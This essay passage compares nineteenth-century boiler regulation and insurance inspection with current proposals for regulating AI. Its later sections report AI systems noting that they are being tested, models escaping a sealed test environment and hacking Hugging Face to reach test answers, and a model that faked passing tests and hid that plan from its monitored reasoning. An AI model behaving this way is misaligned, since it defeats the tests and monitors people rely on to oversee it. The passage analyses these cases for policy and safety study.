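Here t is the thickness, d is the diameter and n is the maximum working pressure in atmospheres, so n − 1 is the pressure above the outside air. Fressoz does not give units for t and d, but millimetres for thickness and centimetres for diameter give plausible results. The standard American boiler of 1852 was about 107 cm across and worked at about 7.5 atmospheres above the outside air. The French rule would have required its walls to be 0.018 × 107 × 7.5 + 3, or about 17 mm, thick, while the American act allowed just over 6 mm.

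The French rule set a factor of safety of ten, meaning that the pressure that should burst a boiler had to be ten times the highest pressure at which its owner could run it. A large factor of safety allows for bad iron, wear and mistakes. French officials wanted thick walls because they expected boilers to wear out and did not rely on regular maintenance.

Thicker walls are not always safer, because when the fire heats the shell directly, heat takes longer to pass through a thick plate to the water and the side facing the fire gets hotter. In 1866 Congress banned plates thicker than three-tenths of an inch (about 7.6 mm) in new steamboat boilers of this kind, so a boiler thick enough for the French rule could have been illegal on the Mississippi.

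In the 1860s about six in every 10,000 boilers exploded each year in both France and Britain, although Britain had no official rule on wall thickness. France dropped its thickness formula in 1865. Fressoz thinks French safety standards still guaranteed a minimum level of safety, and he finds little evidence that they held back invention. The formula may even have encouraged invention, because it required much less metal for narrow vessels. Julien Belleville's successful water-tube boiler heated water in narrow tubes, so it avoided the thick walls that the formula required for wide boilers.

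Leveson writes that high standards were "finally enforced in Britain" in the later nineteenth century. This is misleading for stationary boilers if it means the government enforced the standards. Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, shows that Parliament regulated boilers on passenger steamships and railways but did not make inspection of stationary boilers compulsory during the century. Recorded deaths from stationary boilers rose from 209 in the 1840s to 710 in the 1860s, though better record-keeping accounts for some of the increase.

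Manufacturers set up their own inspection system, partly to keep the government out. In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn formally established an association in Manchester whose inspectors visited members' boilers. He opposed insurance because he thought it would make owners careless. Many owners wanted it anyway, and the association's chief engineer left in 1859 to help found an insurance company. That company mostly sold inspection, charging 17 shillings a year to inspect a boiler and 3 shillings to insure it.

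Fressoz and Bartrip disagree about how well inspection by insurers worked. Fressoz credits the insurers with bringing down the British explosion rate from the 1870s. Their engineers looked inside boilers, tracked corrosion and proposed repairs, while French government engineers visited once a year and examined only the outside. In the 1860s, about two in 10,000 inspected British boilers exploded each year, a third of the national rate. But Bartrip points out that the owners who paid for inspection may have been the careful ones, whose boilers would have been safer anyway. Insurers could refuse to renew a policy on a dangerous boiler, but they couldn't stop the owner from using it. One insurer estimated that in 1870 fewer than a fifth of British boilers were independently inspected.

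Deaths began to fall at about that time, so private inspection is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Bartrip suggests that better construction also helped, especially mild steel, which began to replace wrought iron in 1865, and machine riveting, which became normal in the 1870s. By the 1880s insurers covered about half of British boilers, so inspection could have contributed more to the later decline.

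The inspectors' interests also affected who was blamed for explosions, one of Leveson's main concerns. British insurers wanted owners to be legally liable, because liable owners bought insurance. French government engineers often blamed the workers, since admitting that a boiler was in poor condition would have exposed their own failure to monitor it.

A parliamentary committee rejected compulsory inspection in 1871. Its chairman was on the governing committee of Fairbairn's association. The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 provided only for official inquiries after an explosion, and annual deaths were already well below their peak by then. Fressoz dates the first British regulations for industrial boilers to 1902.

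### The gap between Britain and the United States

Leveson reports that boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States in 1905 and 14 in Britain, a 27-fold difference. But the United States had about 84 million people and the United Kingdom about 43 million, so the death rates were roughly 4.6 and 0.33 per million, a 14-fold difference.

Deaths per boiler would be a better measure, because a country with more boilers will have more explosions even if its boilers are just as safe. Leveson gives no boiler counts for 1905, but Fressoz gives yearly rates for 1882–92. The last column is his figure for deaths divided by his figure for explosions.

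| Country | Deaths per 10,000 boilers | Explosions per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1.4 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Britain | 2.4 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| France | 4.7 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| United States | 29 | 20 | 1.5 |

American boilers exploded about four times as often as British ones, and each explosion killed about three times as many people. The British rates are uncertain because nobody took a census of boilers there, but the gap is too large for counting errors alone to explain. It supports Leveson's view that American boilers were much more dangerous.

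Neither country had national construction rules for factory boilers in those years, so the comparison doesn't show that Britain had better laws. It also doesn't show that private insurance is enough. The United States had a specialist boiler insurer in Hartford from 1867, but Fressoz says it failed to attract customers and reduce the risk as its European counterparts did. He attributes part of the American problem to scattered forest sawmills, which often used poor machinery with very little supervision.

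### The American boiler code

On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. In 1907 Massachusetts created a Board of Boiler Rules to write rules for building boilers, and Ohio followed with its own rules in 1911. Manufacturers who sold boilers across the country could now face different rules in every state. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee in 1911 to write a uniform set, and the first edition of its boiler code is dated 1914.

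For new boilers, the code used a factor of safety of five, the same as Fairbairn's association had recommended and half the old French figure. For example, a steel boiler 60 inches across might have walls half an inch thick, steel that breaks at 55,000 psi, and a riveted seam 85 per cent as strong as the solid plate. Its bursting pressure is the strength of the steel times the wall thickness times the relative strength of the seam, divided by the radius: 55,000 × 0.5 × 0.85 ÷ 30, or about 780 psi. Dividing by five gives a maximum working pressure of about 156 psi. The French formula fixed only the amount of metal, while this calculation also includes the metal's quality and the strength of the seam. The code also banned simple overlapped seams along the length of larger boilers, because cracks could grow out of sight between the plates.

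Engineers wrote the ASME code, but it became compulsory only where a state or city adopted it. Public or insurance inspectors then had to check the boilers. In 1919 state and city officials founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to make enforcement more uniform.

The code's effect is much harder to measure than the 1852 act's. A fair test would compare explosions per boiler in states that adopted the code early and states that adopted it late. A national fall in deaths would not be enough to show that the code worked, because steelmaking and welding also improved in the following decades, and many factories shut down their boilers and bought electricity instead.

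## How the boiler precedent is used in arguments about AI regulation

Several recent papers on AI policy use the history of steam boilers, but few writers in this field seem to cite Leveson's keynote. *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Software Engineering* (2025), which is not about AI policy, does cite it, and shows how easily readers simplify her argument. It describes Leveson as "specifically citing ASME's uniform boiler codes" for managing the risk of explosions, although she mentioned the codes in only one clause. This description suggests a much more straightforward case for regulation than the keynote contains.

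### System safety and AI

Leveson's later work on system safety has had a more direct influence on AI. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Dobbe draws seven lessons from Leveson's 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World*. The first is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, which Leveson had already argued in 1992. Dobbe applies it to software that predicts where crimes will happen. Engineers can adjust such a program until its outputs pass a statistical test of fairness. But if the police patrol some districts more heavily, they will go on making more arrests there, and engineers who retrain the program on those arrests will build the bias back in. Dobbe therefore wants designers to treat police practice as part of the system they are analysing.

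He also repeats Leveson's complaint about blaming operators. Riverboat engineers were often blamed for failures they could hardly have prevented. European proposals for regulating AI rely on human oversight, and Dobbe cites other researchers' warning that this can put front-line staff in the same position.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, make a similar case with examples such as the *Challenger* explosion, the Therac-25 and the Boeing 737 MAX. AUC, the "area under the curve", is a common measure of how well a model sorts cases. Their best AI example is a program that picked out patients for extra medical care. Its developers used past spending as a stand-in for medical need. American hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated how ill the Black patients were. The developers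 missed this even though they had been worried about bias. Leveson now considers this kind of failure, in which a program correctly follows mistaken requirements, the main problem with software.

### Specific rules and a central agency

Lindsey (2026), a law student at Washington University in St Louis, makes the most detailed use of the steamboat laws. In *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, Lindsey uses them to criticise S.B. 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to assess the risk of catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down completely. Lindsey concludes from the acts of 1838, 1852 and 1871 that a good law sets specific rules, has a central expert agency enforce them, and controls how people use a technology as well as how they build it.

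Lindsey has reasonable evidence for specific rules. The 1838 act required "suitable" lifeboats without saying how many, and in July 1852 the steamboat *Henry Clay* burned on the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats. At least 70 people died. Lindsey infers from the officers' acquittal that the boat had a licence, so an inspector had presumably thought two lifeboats enough. The explosion figures also support his argument. They show no improvement after the vague 1838 act and a large one after the detailed act, although better pumps were spreading at the same time.

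The argument for a central agency is weaker. Lindsey says steamboat safety needed no further massive reform after 1871, but he gives no accident rates, and the economists' figures stop in 1860. He also faults S.B. 1047 for leaving technical details to a state agency and a new Board of Frontier Models, and compares this to the gaps in the 1838 act. But in 1838 Congress left the details to individual inspectors, who each decided what was safe. A single board setting rules for everyone is much closer to the 1871 system, which Lindsey admires.

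Lindsey points out that the 1852 act limited boiler pressure but did not ban racing, and he credits the 1871 act with letting inspectors limit passenger numbers. But the 1852 act already had a passenger limit, and the *Sultana* was carrying more than five times its legal number when it exploded. The *Sultana* is therefore better evidence for enforcing rules about how steamboats are used than for adding new ones.

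Lindsey's best criticism of S.B. 1047 is about its threshold. The bill covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Lindsey cites a projection that the cost of 10²⁶ operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029, which would exempt many equally large models. The state agency could have changed the number of operations from 2027, but not the dollar figure. Lindsey also cites DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, which was trained with about 3 per cent of the threshold's operations and 6 per cent of its dollar figure, yet beat leading models from a few months earlier on one benchmark.

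The comparison with boilers is also less useful here. Congress could be specific in 1852 because the stress in a boiler wall depends on the pressure, the diameter and the thickness of the iron, all of which an inspector could measure to work out a safe pressure for a boiler of any size. Nobody has a formula that connects the number of training operations to the harm a model can do. Lindsey is right that vague laws work badly, but legislators can't write an AI equivalent of the 110 psi limit just by deciding to be precise.

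AI models are also harder to test than boilers. The water-pressure test of the 1850s used cold water, so it couldn't show how the iron would behave when it overheated, but the boiler was no stronger on the day of the test than on any other day. An AI model may respond to signs that somebody is testing it. Researchers have found statements in models' written reasoning, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, that they are probably being tested. This doesn't prove that the models behave better as a result, but an inspector can't be sure that good behaviour in such a test will continue in ordinary use.

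A model can also interfere with the test. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank paper by Gregory Allen, reports that OpenAI had switched off the models' safety guardrails and put them in a sealed environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software meant to contain them, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, where they believed the test answers were stored.

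Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, and would presumably look for the hazard in OpenAI's whole arrangement. That would be a sensible place to start, because people chose to remove the guardrails and rely on the containment. But unlike a boiler inspection, the analysis would also have to treat the model as something that searches for ways around a barrier.

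Lindsey himself warns against regulating too hard and too early. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle and limited speeds to four miles an hour, or two in towns. Parliament had heavy steam engines in mind, but the rules also applied to light motor cars until 1896. Many commentators think Britain lost its early lead in the car industry because of the Act. Lindsey repeats the claim but says proving it is beyond the scope of his article. He also describes laws that did too little, but he doesn't explain how a legislator could have known in advance whether a law would do too little or too much.

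### Deploying first

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas at Austin, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same steamboat acts. In *America's Forgotten Secret to Innovation*, a June 2026 brief for the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, he argues that Americans have usually deployed a new technology first, then measured the harm, then regulated what proved harmful. He wants them to do the same with AI. He takes his history partly from Burke, so where he and Leveson agree on the facts, they may both be relying on Burke's article.

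Frazier notes that the price of shipping 100 pounds of goods upriver from New Orleans to Louisville fell from $5 in 1815 to 25 cents in 1860, and that the journey shrank from almost three weeks to less than one. He attributes these gains to years of trial and error by boat owners and crews, which he thinks stricter rules might have prevented.

He writes that Congress aimed the 1838 act at engineers instead of boilers and that "fourteen years of preventable deaths followed", which is a considerable concession from someone arguing for late regulation. He treats the act as a warning against legislating before anyone has identified the harm precisely. But Congress passed it 31 years after Robert Fulton's *Clermont* began the steamboat era on the Hudson, so it was hardly premature. The act also covered boilers, but it set no test for the inspector to apply.

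Frazier also says that the Franklin Institute had found the right target. The House of Representatives had ordered the Institute's investigation, and the Institute had advised Congress on what a law should contain, despite Frazier's claim that its research "did not reach Congress". Congress knew enough to write a better act than it did, so waiting for more evidence would not have solved that problem.

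Frazier's argument about the effects of stricter steamboat rules has a similar weakness. He says it is "unknowable" whether they would have led to a better outcome, since people kept off the boats might have died in accidents with horses. He then concludes that more cautious policies would not have matched the gains America made. If the first claim is right, he can't know that either. River traffic grew after the 1852 act, which at least suggests that strict rules did not cripple the industry.

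Frazier is more convincing on how to write a law that legislators can correct. Congress left the 1838 act in place for 14 years with little sign that it worked. He recommends expiry dates, required reports and a stated measure of success, and he complains that most state AI bills have none of these. He praises Utah, where an AI company can negotiate exemptions from some laws or a cap on penalties in return for sharing information with the state. One company there uses AI to speed up prescription renewals for patients with chronic conditions while the state evaluates its safety. A scheme like this could produce the evidence Congress lacked about the 1838 act.

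Frazier also sees differences between boilers and AI, which he uses to argue for patience. He writes that boilers clearly caused explosions, while the link between AI companions and poor mental health is much less certain. He is right about the mental health evidence, but people in 1838 could see that boilers exploded without agreeing on why. Frazier himself quotes Gregory Sandukas, who wrote about the explosions as a Harvard law student and thought that "nothing was clear-cut during this period". Congress passed an effective law in 1852 while engineers were still arguing about the causes.

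The main objection to deploying first is that some accidents may be too large to learn from. Leveson warned in the keynote that even a few accidents may be disastrous in some computer-controlled systems. The average steamboat explosion killed 11 people, and the country could survive hundreds of explosions while it worked out what to do. Frazier's method uses early harms as evidence, so it depends on those harms being small. They probably are when a chatbot gives bad advice, but they may not be when a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Frazier has no separate rule for such cases.

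Neither side can entirely avoid the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British writer David Collingridge. While a technology is new, governments can change its course easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing course is expensive. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls AI a classic case of this dilemma.

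### Insurers as inspectors

Some writers hope that insurers can set safety rules faster than legislatures can. Cristian Trout, who works at a start-up that sells AI insurance, makes the case in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026). A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but gets no reward for protecting them. A company that insures the whole street benefits from that protection because it pays for fewer fires, so it has a reason to fund research, inspect buildings and charge careful owners less. Trout thinks an insurer covering several AI companies would have the same reason to pay for safety work that each company would rather leave to its competitors.

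His examples are fire, electricity, cars and nuclear power. The CSIS paper also relies on fire codes and car insurance, and mentions steam only in passing. This is a little surprising, because British boiler insurers, whose main service was inspection, came very close to what both writers want.

The boiler record only partly supports the case for insurance, because the owners who paid for inspection may have been more careful to begin with. Fairbairn feared that insurance would make owners careless. Economists call this problem moral hazard, and Trout's 2025 paper is largely about it. He argues that insurance reduces harm only when insurers prevent more harm than their customers cause by taking less care once covered. He expects this to happen most often with catastrophic risks, where companies tend to be overconfident and could not pay for all the damage anyway.

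By contrast, more than 60 American insurance groups have filed to exclude AI from business policies, and state regulators have approved over 80 per cent of the requests, according to CSIS. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) asks whether the average medium-sized business knows that its general liability policy may no longer cover AI. Specialist insurers do offer cover, but usually for no more than $25 million to $50 million per customer. An owner who was refused cover after a boiler inspection at least learned that something was wrong, but a blanket AI exclusion gives companies no such information and gives careful ones no reason to stay careful.

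In his CSIS paper, Allen argues that the biggest obstacle is that insurers can't see how their customers use AI. A boiler inspector could climb inside and measure the corrosion, but an AI insurer often doesn't know which model a customer is running or whether the promised safeguards exist. Allen wants governments to license independent organisations to check these things. The idea comes from Fathom, a non-profit that sponsored the paper.

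Even with perfect inspection, many customers could still fail at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, and each has a 1 per cent chance every year of losing $1 million. The insurer expects 100 claims a year, costing $100 million. If the losses are independent, it will almost never receive more than 140 claims, so a modest reserve is enough. Suppose instead that all 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, which has a 1 per cent chance each year of a defect that affects them all. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $10 billion in a year when the defect occurs.

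Boiler failures were mostly independent, since an explosion in Leeds did not weaken a boiler in Bristol. AI failures may be more closely linked because many deployments rely on the same models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80 per cent of deployments. Knight and Leveson's experiment raised the same question on a much smaller scale, by examining whether separately written programs fail independently.

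Trout and colleagues, who include employees of insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, believe the insurance industry could offer cover worth billions by 2030. They want insurers to share accident data and to test AI systems directly, because past losses will be a poor guide to a technology that changes so quickly. But they recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures at the big model providers for now, since nobody can yet insure those losses. For the worst cases, they suggest a fund owned jointly by the AI developers and backed by the government. Their plan might improve everyday safety a good deal, but it would leave the largest risks to the institutions that private insurance was supposed to replace.

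CSIS reports that the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are less worried about the exclusions, and expect a separate market for AI insurance to develop, as one did for cyber insurance. But Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied the cyber market, found that insurers competed on price and did little to improve their customers' security. A market for AI insurance could therefore grow without making AI much safer.

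Hartford Steam Boiler, the American boiler insurer founded in Hartford in the 1860s and now called HSB, has announced liability cover for small businesses that use AI (HSB, 2026). The examples in its press release include using someone else's content in a marketing brochure and publishing a defamatory blog post. The company planned to add the cover to policies sold by partner insurers once regulators approved. The cover is useful to a shop or an estate agent, but it has little to do with preventing a failure in a leading AI model. Even HSB doesn't seem to regard AI as a risk like boilers. Snape, in *AI liability emerges as "the new cyber" for SMEs*, reports that the company's head of product compares it to cyber risk.

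### Treating the warning instead of the danger

Leveson mainly argued that boiler safety devices fall short when their designers don't understand how accidents happen. The 1852 act is a partial exception because its water-pressure test could find weak boilers by measuring their strength directly, even though engineers still knew little about how steam built up in a boiler. Regulators can sometimes manage without a full theory if they can test for the property that matters.

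An OpenAI experiment shows what can happen when a remedy targets the wrong thing, though neither the researchers nor Leveson compared it with boilers. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model trained on programming tasks sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model often stated its plan to cheat in its written reasoning. When the researchers penalised such reasoning, it learned to leave the plan out but went on cheating.

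Baker and colleagues advise developers against putting strong training pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning, because they could lose a useful way to notice when it cheats. French boiler attendants lost a similar warning when they poured cold water on the fusible plates. This stopped the plates from melting, but the boiler was still dangerous.
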